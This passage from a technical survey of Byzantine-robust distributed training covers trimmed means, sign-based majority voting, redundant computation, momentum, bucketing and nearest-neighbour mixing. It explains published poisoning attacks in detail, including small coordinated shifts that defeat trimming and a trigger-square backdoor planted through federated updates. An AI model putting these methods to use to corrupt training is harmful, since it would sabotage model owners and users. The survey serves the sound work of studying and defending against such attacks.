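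Workers can sometimes reduce heterogeneity before they report. Suppose two honest workers have losses x²/2 and 9x²/2, which are both minimized at 0. At x = 1 their gradients are 1 and 9. If a Byzantine worker sends any number in between, trimming with f = 1 discards both honest gradients and keeps the false one. In Wu and Shi's method, each worker divides its gradient by the curvature of its own loss and reports the parameter value that this step would reach. Both honest workers then report 0, so trimming returns 0 whatever the third worker sends.

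In their simulations, 20 workers held 90 observations each, and 20 per cent of them sent reversed, enlarged reports. As heterogeneity went from none to its highest setting, the error with calibrated reports rose from 0.152 to 0.191, while the error from trimming raw gradients rose from 0.458 to 0.689. However, the two methods also differed in starting points and tuning. In a matched comparison under the same attack at the highest heterogeneity, multiplying raw gradients by four gave an error of 0.176, slightly lower than the 0.183 with calibration. Larger steps may therefore account for much of the difference.

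### Training without a server

Nodes can also train without a server if each keeps its own copy of the model. In each round, a node takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the updated model to its neighbours, and then replaces that model with the trimmed mean of it and the models it received. This combines training with the consensus procedures of earlier sections, so the network's layout matters again.

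Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analyse this procedure for a group of robust rules that includes the trimmed mean. If the honest nodes are well enough connected and few enough of their neighbours are faulty, the honest models converge to one another. Part of the remaining error comes from faulty neighbours and is larger in sparse networks. The rest arises because rules such as the trimmed mean can give some honest nodes more influence than others, so that the common model minimises an unevenly weighted average of the honest losses. This can happen even if no node is faulty.

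### When the plain average does better

Peng and colleagues find that a weighted mean without trimming can beat robust rules under label poisoning, in which a faulty node follows the protocol but trains on data with false labels. The node's gradients are misleading but not arbitrarily large. If the honest nodes' data differ strongly, a poisoned gradient may be no further from the honest average than an honest one.

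Trimming can discard the only positive examples of a class when nodes hold different data. Suppose ten nodes, all linked to one another, each hold MNIST images of a different handwritten digit. They start from the same model, which gives every digit a probability of 0.1, and trim with f = 1. For the weights that score the digit 3, the node with the 3s has a gradient of −0.9 times its average pixel values, and the other nine have gradients of +0.1 times theirs. Pixel values are never negative, so the node with the 3s reports the smallest gradient for each of these weights, and trimming discards it. The same happens for every other digit. Averaging would keep these gradients, and one mislabelling node out of ten can shift the average only by a limited amount.

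Peng and colleagues show that, when data are sufficiently heterogeneous, the squared error of the weighted mean is proportional to δ², where δ is the poisoned share of the whole network. For robust rules that follow a unanimous honest majority, including the trimmed mean, the best possible guarantee is proportional to δ_max², where δ_max is the largest poisoned share in any honest node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself. The weighted mean therefore has the better guarantee whenever poisoned nodes are more concentrated around some honest node than in the network overall.

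The experiments used ten nodes, one of them poisoned, and three network layouts. The poisoned node changed each label b to 9 − b on MNIST and reversed the labels in the same way on CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Depending on the experiment, the nodes held similar data, moderately different data, or entirely separate classes.

| Layout | δ | δ_max | Result when each node held separate classes |
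|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle (densely linked) | 1/10 | 1/9 | Most robust rules lost accuracy; the weighted mean was among the best |
| Line | 1/10 | not stated | Trimming lost much of its accuracy; the weighted mean was best |
| Fan (honest nodes in a line, all linked to the poisoned node) | 1/10 | 1/3 | Trimming lost much of its accuracy; the weighted mean was best |

In the fan, δ_max² is about eleven times δ². In the line, the poisoned node splits the honest nodes into two groups, and trimming can stop information from passing between them. When all nodes held similar data, the advantage disappeared. All methods did well in the two-castle and line layouts, and in the fan some robust rules did better than the weighted mean.

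These results depend on the poisoned node following the protocol. A node that can send any vector can move a plain average anywhere, so the weighted mean is a reasonable choice only if bad labels are the main risk and something else prevents arbitrary messages.

### Clients that come and go

In federated learning, clients such as phones, hospitals or airlines keep their own data, and only some may be available in any round. The limit on faulty clients must hold among those whose reports the server combines in that round. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four clients to predict the remaining life of jet engines. When two of the four colluded, the trimmed mean and the median failed as completely as plain averaging. Krum withstood the attack, although no general guarantee covers two false clients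 out of four.

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often a random set of active clients contains too many Byzantine ones. They consider 200 clients, 30 of them Byzantine (15 per cent), and a rule that tolerates a Byzantine share below about one third. If each client takes part in a round with probability 0.02, about four are active on average. The Byzantine share then reaches the limit in more than 21 per cent of rounds, because one Byzantine client among three active clients is enough to reach it. If rounds are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds is about 90 per cent.

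More participants make the share less variable, but the server still needs a margin. Suppose 20 of the 200 clients are active, chosen at random, and the server trims 15 per cent of the values from each end, so f = 3. By the formula that Maric and Abbas use, more than three active clients are Byzantine in about 35 per cent of rounds. With f = 6, the number of Byzantine clients exceeds f in 1.6 per cent of rounds. With f = 9, it does so in only about one round in 10,000, but the server then averages only two values per coordinate and discards most of the honest information.

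Attackers may also choose when to take part. If the 30 Byzantine clients participate three times as often as the honest ones, their expected share of active clients rises from 15 to about 35 per cent.

One remedy is to skip rounds with too few clients. Maric and Abbas simulated this for the coordinate-wise median, with each client active 3 per cent of the time and a minimum of eight clients. Skipping removed the sudden errors that false reports had caused, but training took much longer because about three quarters of rounds had fewer than eight clients. Storing reports until eight had arrived restored most of the speed. Neither method guarantees an honest majority, since a random group of eight still has about a 2 per cent chance of containing four or more Byzantine clients.

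## Majority votes on gradient signs and on repeated computations

Gradients that workers compute on different data almost never match exactly, so a server cannot take a majority vote on them directly. It can take a vote if workers report only the sign of each coordinate, or if several workers compute the same gradient from the same data.

### Voting on signs

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, analyse the first approach. In each round:

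1. Every worker computes a gradient on a random batch of its data and sends the server the sign of each coordinate.
2. The server adds up the signs for each coordinate and returns the sign of the total.
3. Every worker moves each parameter by a fixed step in the direction opposite to the returned sign.

In the earlier example, four honest workers had the gradients (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 3) and (2, 4), and a Byzantine worker sent (−100, 4.2). The majority sign is positive in both coordinates, by four votes to one in the first and unanimously in the second. The −100 counts as only one vote. But the vote also ignores the size of the honest gradients, so both parameters move by the same amount even though the honest averages are 2 and 4.

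Sending the sign of a gradient value takes one bit in each direction, instead of the usual 32 for the full value. For a model with 25 million parameters, each worker sends about 3 megabytes per round instead of 100. The speedup is smaller than this 32-fold reduction in data. When Bernstein and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on 7 to 15 machines, communication was often about four times as fast as with a standard library, and training took about 25 per cent less time, with slightly lower test accuracy.

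Without a server, the traffic saved by sending signs depends on the number of workers. Mishra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SignMuon*, describe a layout in which every worker receives all the others' signs and counts them itself. They estimate that eight workers need an eighth of the traffic of averaging 32-bit gradients, and that the saving disappears at 64 workers. They used sign votes to train language models of up to 1.56 billion parameters on eight GPUs. In 30-minute runs without Byzantine workers, their method reached the lowest validation loss of the four sign-based methods they compared. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) studies similar two-way voting for Lion, another sign-based training method.

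### The convergence theorem and its adversary

The theorem by Bernstein and colleagues assumes that the noise in each gradient coordinate is symmetric and has a single peak. Without this assumption, the most likely sign can differ from the sign of the mean. For example, a coordinate that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise has a mean of 4.1 but is negative nine times out of ten. With symmetric, single-peaked noise, an honest worker reports the correct sign with probability q > ½ unless the true value is 0. Bernstein and colleagues found noise close to this form in a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, and larger batches tend to make the noise more symmetric.

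Suppose a share δ < ½ of the n workers is adversarial, and training runs for K rounds with K data points per worker in each. If the loss is also smooth and the noise has bounded variance, then

(average gradient size)² ≤ (4/K) × [σ/((1 − 2δ)√n) + √(LΔ)]².

Gradient size here means the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. σ and L are the sums of the coordinates' noise levels and curvature limits, and Δ is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss. The gradient tends to 0 as K grows. If three of seven workers are adversarial, 1/(1 − 2δ) is 7, so the noise term is seven times as large as it would be without them.

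The theorem covers only the "blind multiplicative adversary", a Byzantine worker that may multiply each coordinate of its own gradient by any number but must choose the numbers before seeing the gradient. This includes workers that invert, enlarge or randomise their gradients, but excludes those that collude or know the true gradient.

The restriction matters because a worker that inverts its own noisy estimate sometimes votes correctly by accident, with probability 1 − q. If all the adversaries do this, the expected share of correct votes is

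(1 − δ)q + δ(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2δ)(q − ½),

which exceeds one half whenever δ < ½.

Bernstein and colleagues tested this attack on ResNet-50 with seven workers. The model still learned when three of them sent inverted signs, although training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the step size. In a smaller test, they compared the vote with Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that can be set to tolerate at most two faulty workers out of seven. Multi-Krum failed abruptly once more than two workers were adversarial, while the vote lost accuracy more gradually.

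### Workers that know the true gradient

Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, extend the analysis to colluding workers that know the true gradient. Since each worker has one vote per coordinate, the most damaging attack is to vote against the true sign every time. The expected share of correct votes is then only (1 − δ)q, which exceeds one half if

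δ < 1 − 1/(2q).

At q = 0.9 the vote tolerates up to 44 per cent Byzantine workers, but at q = 0.6 it tolerates only 17 per cent. If the true value of a coordinate is a tenth of the noise, the theory guarantees a q of only about 0.53, at which the vote tolerates 5 per cent. A batch 100 times as large cuts the noise to a tenth, which raises the guaranteed q to 0.79 and the tolerable share to 37 per cent.

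The true gradient shrinks as the model approaches an optimum, so unless batches grow, q falls towards one half and the tolerable share of Byzantine workers falls towards 0. In one ResNet-18 run by Bernstein and colleagues, the signal in every coordinate had fallen below 1.15 times its noise by about the fortieth pass through the data.

Mengoli and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 27 workers. The Byzantine workers pooled their gradients to estimate the true signs and sent the opposite signs. With batches of 64, training failed when more than a third of workers were Byzantine. With batches of 512, it succeeded even when 13 of the 27 were. They ran each setting only once, but the improvement with larger batches agrees with the formula.

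Voting in stages lowers the tolerance further. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system that keeps individual signs private. Each local server obtains the majority sign of its own devices, and a central server combines these results in a weighted vote. With three local servers of equal weight and three devices each, four Byzantine devices can decide the outcome if two servers have two of them each. In a single vote among all nine devices, the five honest ones would outvote them if they agreed.

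### When honest workers have different data

A majority vote on gradient signs can move a parameter in the wrong direction even if every worker is honest and there is no noise. Suppose three workers' gradients for one parameter are 1, 1 and −5. Their mean is −1, so the server should increase the parameter to reduce the average loss. But two of the three signs are positive, so the server decreases it.

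*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains this by proving that the majority sign is the sign of the median gradient when the number of workers is odd and the median is not 0. For example, if the median is positive, more than half of the gradients are positive. Sign voting therefore shares the median's bias when workers hold different data. In the paper's example, three workers have the losses (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 4.33, but voting brings x to about 2, where the mean gradient is still −2.33.

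Larger batches don't remove this bias, and some noise is useful. Chen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with ten machines that each held only one or two of the ten digits. Accuracy was very poor when the machines computed their gradients without noise, and improved when they added random noise before taking signs.

To see why noise helps, suppose each worker adds a random number, drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, to its gradient g and votes the sign of the sum. It then votes plus with probability (10 + g)/20. For the gradients 1, 1 and −5, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.25, so the expected average vote is −0.1, a tenth of the mean gradient. Workers with gradients larger in magnitude vote for their true sign more reliably, so the votes carry information about magnitude that plain signs discard. The three-worker majority is now minus 57 per cent of the time. With 300 workers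 in the same proportions, it would be minus about 96 per cent of the time.

*Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) shows that, with randomised signs, the error from heterogeneity shrinks as the number of workers grows. With few workers, the majority can still be biased. For example, gradients of 9, −4 and −4 have a positive mean, but the majority of their randomised signs is negative slightly more than half the time.

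Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods*, remove this remaining bias. Each worker averages its recent gradients and sends randomised signs of the result. If the server returns the ordinary majority, their bound includes an error of order 1/√n per coordinate that does not shrink with longer training. If the server also randomises its reply, returning plus with probability (1 + average vote)/2, the expected reply is proportional to the mean of the workers' averages, and the bound tends to 0 as training continues. The proof requires a known limit on the size of gradients but does not assume symmetric noise. In tests on CIFAR-100 with eight nodes, the second version was the most accurate of the sign-based methods.

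Alternatively, a worker can record what it lost by sending only a sign and add it to its next gradient. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) prove in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* that this restores the convergence rate of ordinary training, although Jiang and colleagues note that it requires sending more than the signs.

Randomising signs can weaken the defence against Byzantine workers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for added noise. Suppose every honest gradient is 1. Without noise, all honest workers vote plus and outvote any Byzantine minority. With uniform noise between −10 and 10, each honest worker votes plus only 55 per cent of the time, and by the formula above the tolerable Byzantine share falls from one half to 9 per cent.

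### Voting on repeated computations

A server that can give the same data to several workers can avoid the bias altogether. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, and all workers in a group compute the sum of gradients on the same data. At most f workers are Byzantine, so at least f + 1 copies in each group match. The server takes the majority copy from each group and adds the results.

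This recovers the exact gradient, so after every step the model is identical to one trained without Byzantine workers. It works even when groups have different data. If three groups' correct gradients are 1, 1 and −5, the server obtains their mean of −1. However, the vote only guards against false calculations. If the data are false, honest workers will agree on a misleading gradient. The method also doesn't suit hospitals or phones that can't share their data.

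Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that exact recovery from the workers' reports alone requires at least 2f + 1 copies on average, because 2f copies could split evenly between a true value and a false one.

Redundancy slows the computation. Suppose 33 workers process a batch of 33 equal parts, and each part takes a worker one second. Without redundancy, the computation takes one second. With f = 1, the workers form eleven groups of three, and each worker processes three parts in three seconds. With f = 5, they form three groups of eleven, and the computation takes eleven seconds.

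Adding workers speeds up the computation only to a limit if the Byzantine share stays the same. With n workers, f of them Byzantine, each must process a share (2f + 1)/n of the batch. If f is 10 per cent of n, this share is always more than a fifth, so the computation can never be more than five times as fast as on a single machine.

The effect on total training time depends on how long communication takes. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-152, a large image classifier, with 45 workers. In each round, five workers chosen at random sent a constant false vector. The table gives average seconds per round, including for the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all reported gradients.

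| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.64 | 27.99 | 0.09 | 29.72 |
| Majority of copies | 20.81 | 39.36 | 7.98 | 68.15 |
| Geometric median | 1.72 | 39.74 | 212.31 | 253.77 |

Computing gradients took almost 13 times as long with redundancy, but the whole round took only 2.3 times as long because communication was slow. On a faster network, the overall slowdown would be closer to the elevenfold increase in computation. The comparison did not include the trimmed mean, which takes much less computation than the geometric median.

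### Why honest copies can differ

The order of additions can change the rounded result, as it can when nodes repeat a neighbour's calculation. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. Honest workers may therefore return slightly different gradients if their processors add the same numbers in different orders. With f = 1, two differing honest copies and a false one leave the server with three different reports and no majority. With f = 5, the six honest copies could split three to three between two types of processor while five colluding workers send identical false copies, so a rule that took the most common copy would accept the false one.

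*Verde* (2025) addresses this with a software library, RepOps, that makes common machine-learning operations give identical bits on different hardware. RepOps added about 60 per cent to the running time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a complete language-model training run that anyone can reproduce bit for bit on processors from several manufacturers. Its matrix multiplications were several times slower than standard 16-bit ones. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences when running a trained model by using whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition.

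### Fewer copies

With f + 1 copies, at least one comes from an honest worker, so the result is correct if they all match. If they differ, the server knows that at least one is wrong but not which. In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024) let the server find out by computing a few gradients itself.

Suppose three workers, two of them Byzantine, each report the sum of the same eight gradients. The server picks two workers whose sums differ and asks both for the sum of the first four gradients. Subtracting each answer from that worker's total gives its sum for the last four, so the two workers must disagree on at least one half. The server keeps halving the disputed part until it reaches a single gradient. It computes that gradient itself, which exposes at least one liar, and repeats the process if the remaining workers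 disagree. In the worst case, it computes two gradients and asks 14 questions, compared with 24 if it asked every worker for every gradient.

Additional copies reduce the server's work. With f + u copies, the server computes at most f/u gradients, rounded down. For f = 5, that means at most five gradients with six copies, one with eight, and none with eleven. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible when workers are in fixed groups, and *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (2024) extends the approach to other ways of distributing the data. To use fewer copies, the server needs access to the data and must wait for extra messages. With f = 5, six copies and 1,024 data points per group, the upper bound is 105 rounds of questions for one training step.

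*Verde* applies a similar search to whole training runs. Trainers store checkpoints and short fingerprints of them. If their results differ, a referee finds the first disputed training step, then the first disputed operation within it, and recomputes only that operation. This works only if honest trainers get bit-for-bit identical results, so Verde's developers built RepOps.

Other methods check workers without repeating all their work. Recomputing a random sample of operations takes little computation but can miss a false result. If a worker falsifies 1 per cent of its operations, checking 100 at random catches it 63 per cent of the time, but the same check would almost certainly miss a single false operation among a million. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks workers that each hold only some of a model's layers. In tests with hundreds of workers, its F1 score, which penalises both missed attackers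 and false accusations, was above 90 per cent. A worker could also attach a cryptographic proof that its result is correct, so the computation would need to be run only once. But *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that producing such a proof can take more work than the computation itself, and that most proof systems need exact arithmetic, so they are poorly suited to approximate calculations.

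## False updates that stay within the honest range, and the defences

If workers keep their own data, the server has no duplicate gradients to vote on, and a false gradient that lies within the range of the honest ones looks honest. Trimming limits how far such reports can move the result in one round, but colluding workers can push the result in the same direction every round.

### One coordinate with fifty workers

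Suppose 50 workers report gradients for one parameter. The 40 honest reports follow a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1. The other ten workers are Byzantine and all report −0.75, one standard deviation below the honest mean. The server trims with f = 10.

On average, 6.3 of the 40 honest reports lie below −0.75. The server discards those and 3.7 of the false reports, so 6.3 false reports survive. It also discards the ten highest reports, all of which are honest. The 23.7 remaining honest reports average 0.13 below the honest mean, and the false reports lie 1 below it, so the trimmed mean is (23.7 × 0.13 + 6.3 × 1)/30 = 0.31 below the honest mean, at −0.06. The sign is wrong, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

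The table compares this with false reports of −1,000. The table also includes a variant of trimming that averages the 30 values nearest the median. All figures exclude chance variation between rounds.

| Rule | False reports of −0.75 | False reports of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 | −199.8 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 10 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Average of the 30 values nearest the median | −0.26 | 0.06 |

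The plain average does better than either kind of trimming against small shifts, but extreme reports ruin it. Ordinary trimming discards all ten reports of −1,000, but they still bias the result because the server also discards the ten highest honest reports. The variant handles extreme reports well but does badly with moderate ones, because they are close enough to the median that none of them are discarded.

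A constant bias of 0.31 per round accumulates over time, while honest errors largely cancel out. The average of 40 honest gradients has a random error of about 0.16. Over 100 rounds, such errors typically add up to 1.6, while the bias adds up to 31. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, the parameter drifts away from its optimum until the true gradient reaches 0.31 and offsets the bias, and further training does not bring it closer.

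### Attacks published in 2019

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that uses small shifts. The Byzantine workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from their own honest computations, so they don't need anyone else's data. They all report the mean plus z standard deviations.

The attacker chooses z by working out how many honest workers must lie beyond the false value for that value to become the median. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, two honest workers are enough. About 4 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above its mean, so z can be 1.75. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, the same calculation gives only about 0.6, but attacks with shifts of 1 and 1.5 still did damage in the experiments.

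The main test used 51 workers and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6 per cent of test images correctly. When about 20 per cent of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 45 per cent under the trimming variant that averages values near the median, by 28 per cent under plain averaging and by 66 per cent under Krum. These must be relative falls, since accuracy started below 66 per cent. Accuracy was therefore about 33 per cent with trimming and 43 per cent with plain averaging, matching the order in the table above.

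An even smaller shift can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain mark. Baruch and colleagues marked images with a bright square in the corner, used 12 Byzantine workers, and limited the shift to 0.2 standard deviations. Under trimming, the CIFAR-10 model put 80.7 per cent of marked images in the attacker's class, compared with 7.3 per cent under plain averaging. The trimmed model's accuracy on ordinary images fell only to 55.6 per cent.

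*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that bounding the distance between the server's result and the honest average is the wrong guarantee. Training makes progress only if the result points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, and when that gradient is small, a small error can reverse the result's direction. In the paper's example, three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine workers report −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average of 0.1.

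When honest workers outnumber Byzantine workers by one, the Byzantine workers can provably give the median the wrong expected sign in every coordinate if each coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest workers and σ is the standard deviation of their reports. For 13 honest workers out of 25, the threshold is 0.29σ. The true gradient shrinks during training, so it eventually falls below this threshold. In CIFAR-10 experiments with 13 honest and 12 Byzantine workers, training under the median failed when the Byzantine workers reported the honest average with its sign reversed, and stalled when they reported zeros. The results also apply to a trimmed mean that drops the 12 highest and 12 lowest values in each coordinate, because only the median remains.

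*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes an attack on ordinary trimming that uses reports just outside the honest range. For each parameter, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower it. If it would rise, the Byzantine workers report values slightly below the lowest honest one, and if it would fall, they report values slightly above the highest. More extreme reports would not shift the trimmed mean any further and would be easier to detect.

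In the experiments, 20 of 100 workers were Byzantine and the server trimmed 20 values from each end. An attacker that saw only its own workers' updates had to estimate where the honest range ended. The table gives the share of test examples the model misclassified.

| Data and model | No attack | Attacker sees its own workers | Attacker sees all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 12% | 23% | 52% |
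| MNIST, neural network | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), neural network | 10% | 26% | 28% |
| Tissue images, neural network | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| Breast cancer measurements, neural network | 2% | 14% | 15% |

Trimming still helped against these larger shifts. On a smaller sample of MNIST, the attacker with full knowledge raised the error from 10 to 69 per cent under plain averaging, but only from 12 to 32 per cent under trimming. Whether trimming beats averaging therefore depends on the attack, and an attacker who knows the server's rule can choose an attack to suit it.

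The paper also tested a defence in which the server holds 100 labelled examples and rejects the updates that most increase the loss on them. This brought the error of logistic regression under the partial-knowledge attack back down from 23 to 12 per cent. But when trimming faced an attack designed for Krum, the check raised the error from 15 to 18 per cent, because it can also reject honest updates.

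### Worker momentum

A bias that repeats every round is easier to detect if the server can use information from several rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that some such memory is necessary. They consider any method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' reports in every round. This includes the trimmed mean, the median and Krum, which ignore who sent what in earlier rounds. For any such method and enough workers, there is a strongly convex problem on which the excess loss stays at least of order

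δσ²/μ,

where δ is the Byzantine share, σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. This holds even if all workers draw from the same data.

Their remedy leaves the server's rule unchanged. Each worker keeps a running average m of its gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient g:

new m = (1 − β)g + β × (old m).

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. If the parameters change slowly, averaging preserves the true gradient and cancels most of the noise, so the standard deviation of an honest report falls to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) = 0.23 of its former value.

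In the example with 50 workers, honest reports now have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Byzantine workers that stay one standard deviation below the mean must report 0.02, which shifts the trimmed mean by only 0.07, to 0.18. If they keep reporting −0.75, they are more than four standard deviations below the mean, and the server trims them all and gets about 0.15. The parameter moves in the right direction in both cases.

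The convergence bound improves accordingly. With suitable step sizes and momentum, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

σ√((1/n + δ)/T),

which tends to 0 with longer training. The proof covers any rule whose robustness constant, as Allouah and colleagues define it, is at most of order δ. This includes the trimmed mean as long as the Byzantine share stays clearly below one half.

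The guarantee also requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. If a different group can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. A server must therefore prevent a worker from discarding a bad history by registering again under a new name.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were Byzantine in most tests, and eleven in tests of the attack by Xie and colleagues. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under all the rules they tried, including the trimmed mean. Centred clipping gave the best results. It takes any report farther than a set distance from the previous round's result, pulls it back to that distance, and then averages all the reports. Under the two 2019 attacks they tested, training with centred clipping was nearly as accurate as training without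 attackers.

More recent theory also favours this approach over trimming when few workers are Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues derive a robustness constant, where lower is better, of 2f/(n − 3f) for a closely related rule. With n = 100 workers and f = 10, this is 0.29, compared with 0.84 for the trimmed mean.

### Averaging in random buckets

Momentum reduces the noise within each worker's gradients but not the differences between workers' data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a mimic attack that exploits these differences by having all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker's updates. No filter can tell the copies from the original, so that worker's data has too much influence on the model.

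They tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. When each honest worker held images of only a few digits, accuracy was 92.7 per cent under plain averaging, 64.3 under the median of each coordinate and 37.3 under Krum. When all workers held similar data, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent under all three rules.

One defence adds a step before the usual aggregation rule. The server shuffles the n reports, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and passes the n/s averages to the rule. Averaging s honest reports cuts their variance by a factor of s. Shuffling also groups each worker with different partners over many rounds, so the rule is less likely to ignore the same worker every time.

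However, one Byzantine report contaminates its whole bucket. With 50 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, about nine of the 25 buckets contain at least one false report. The contaminated share rises from 20 to 36 per cent, although most of these buckets also contain an honest report, which halves the shift. With larger buckets, the clean ones soon cease to be a majority. The proof therefore limits the bucket size s to the share of false inputs that the rule can tolerate, divided by the Byzantine share of workers.

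With bucketing, the expected squared error of Krum and of the geometric median falls from the order of the honest variance to δ times that variance. Combined with momentum, the average squared gradient then has a bound of order

δζ² + σ√((δ + 1/n)/T) + 1/T,

where ζ² measures the differences between workers' data and the expression omits constants. The first term is the error from heterogeneity that no algorithm can avoid in general. It disappears if the honest gradients all reach zero at the same parameters, as can happen with a model large enough to fit every worker's data. Even then, the proof requires the differences between workers to be small enough for the given Byzantine share.

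Under the mimic attack, buckets of two raised accuracy from 64.3 to 78.6 per cent for the median, from 37.3 to 53.2 per cent for Krum, and from 78.9 to 91.2 per cent for the geometric median. The geometric median's improved accuracy was close to that of plain averaging.

### Mixing nearest neighbours before trimming

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing depends on luck, since an unfavourable shuffle can spread the false reports over many buckets. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no randomness. The server replaces each of the n vectors with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself, and then trims the n mixed vectors as usual.

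Suppose four honest workers report 1, 2, 3 and 4, a Byzantine worker reports −10, and f = 1. Each honest report's four nearest values, including itself, are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so mixing replaces each honest report with their average, 2.5. It replaces the false report with the average of −10, 1, 2 and 3, which is −1. Trimming then removes −1 and one copy of 2.5, and the result is 2.5, the average of the honest reports. Without mixing, trimming would give 2.

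If the false report is 1 instead, mixing does not help. The five reports become 1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 2.5 and 2.5, and their trimmed mean is 2, the same as without mixing. The false value is now close enough to the honest ones to be included in their averages.

If a rule has robustness constant κ, mixing gives it a constant of at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

This is a large improvement for rules whose κ does not shrink when few workers are Byzantine. For 100 workers and f = 1, the constant for the median falls from 4.1 to 0.41. The trimmed mean's constant is already of the best possible order, but for f = 10 the formula raises it from 0.84 to 1.64. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not explain why mixing helps trimming in practice. Mixing also requires comparing every pair of vectors, so its computation time grows with n², compared with n log n for trimming.

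The tests on MNIST used 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. The honest workers had very different data. All workers used momentum with β = 0.9. Without Byzantine workers, accuracy was 98.0 per cent. The table gives the highest accuracy during training, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift (Baruch and colleagues) | 76.2% | 55.9% | 79.0% |
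| Reversed honest average (Xie and colleagues) | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.9% |
| Wrong labels | 36.9% | 70.2% | 94.8% |
| Reversed own gradient | 27.5% | 51.0% | 84.8% |
| Copy of one honest worker | 89.8% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

Bucketing made trimming worse against both attacks from 2019. With buckets of two, 17 workers form nine buckets, of which up to four can be contaminated. Trimming four values from each end leaves only the median, so trimming and taking the median gave identical results with bucketing.

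Mixing gave the highest accuracy in every row, but its advantage against small shifts was only three points, well within the variation between runs. Even with momentum and mixing, four Byzantine workers lowered the model's accuracy by 19 points. The combination defends well against cruder attacks but does not solve the problem of false reports that resemble honest ones.

### How many clients an attacker can control

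These experiments gave the attacker control of about a fifth of the workers or more. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for federated learning on phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of them would control 250 million devices. Such an attacker would have to buy or break into the phones, avoid detection and keep up with software changes, and could make money more easily through bank fraud or stolen passwords.

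Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker who sends arbitrary updates to control up to 0.01 per cent of clients. For an attacker who can only feed false data to the phones, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The server also selects few clients per round. If it selects 50 at random, about 0.5 per cent of rounds include a compromised client when the attacker controls 0.01 per cent of clients, and about 5 per cent do when the attacker controls 0.1 per cent. A bias then can't build up as it does when the same Byzantine workers report every round.

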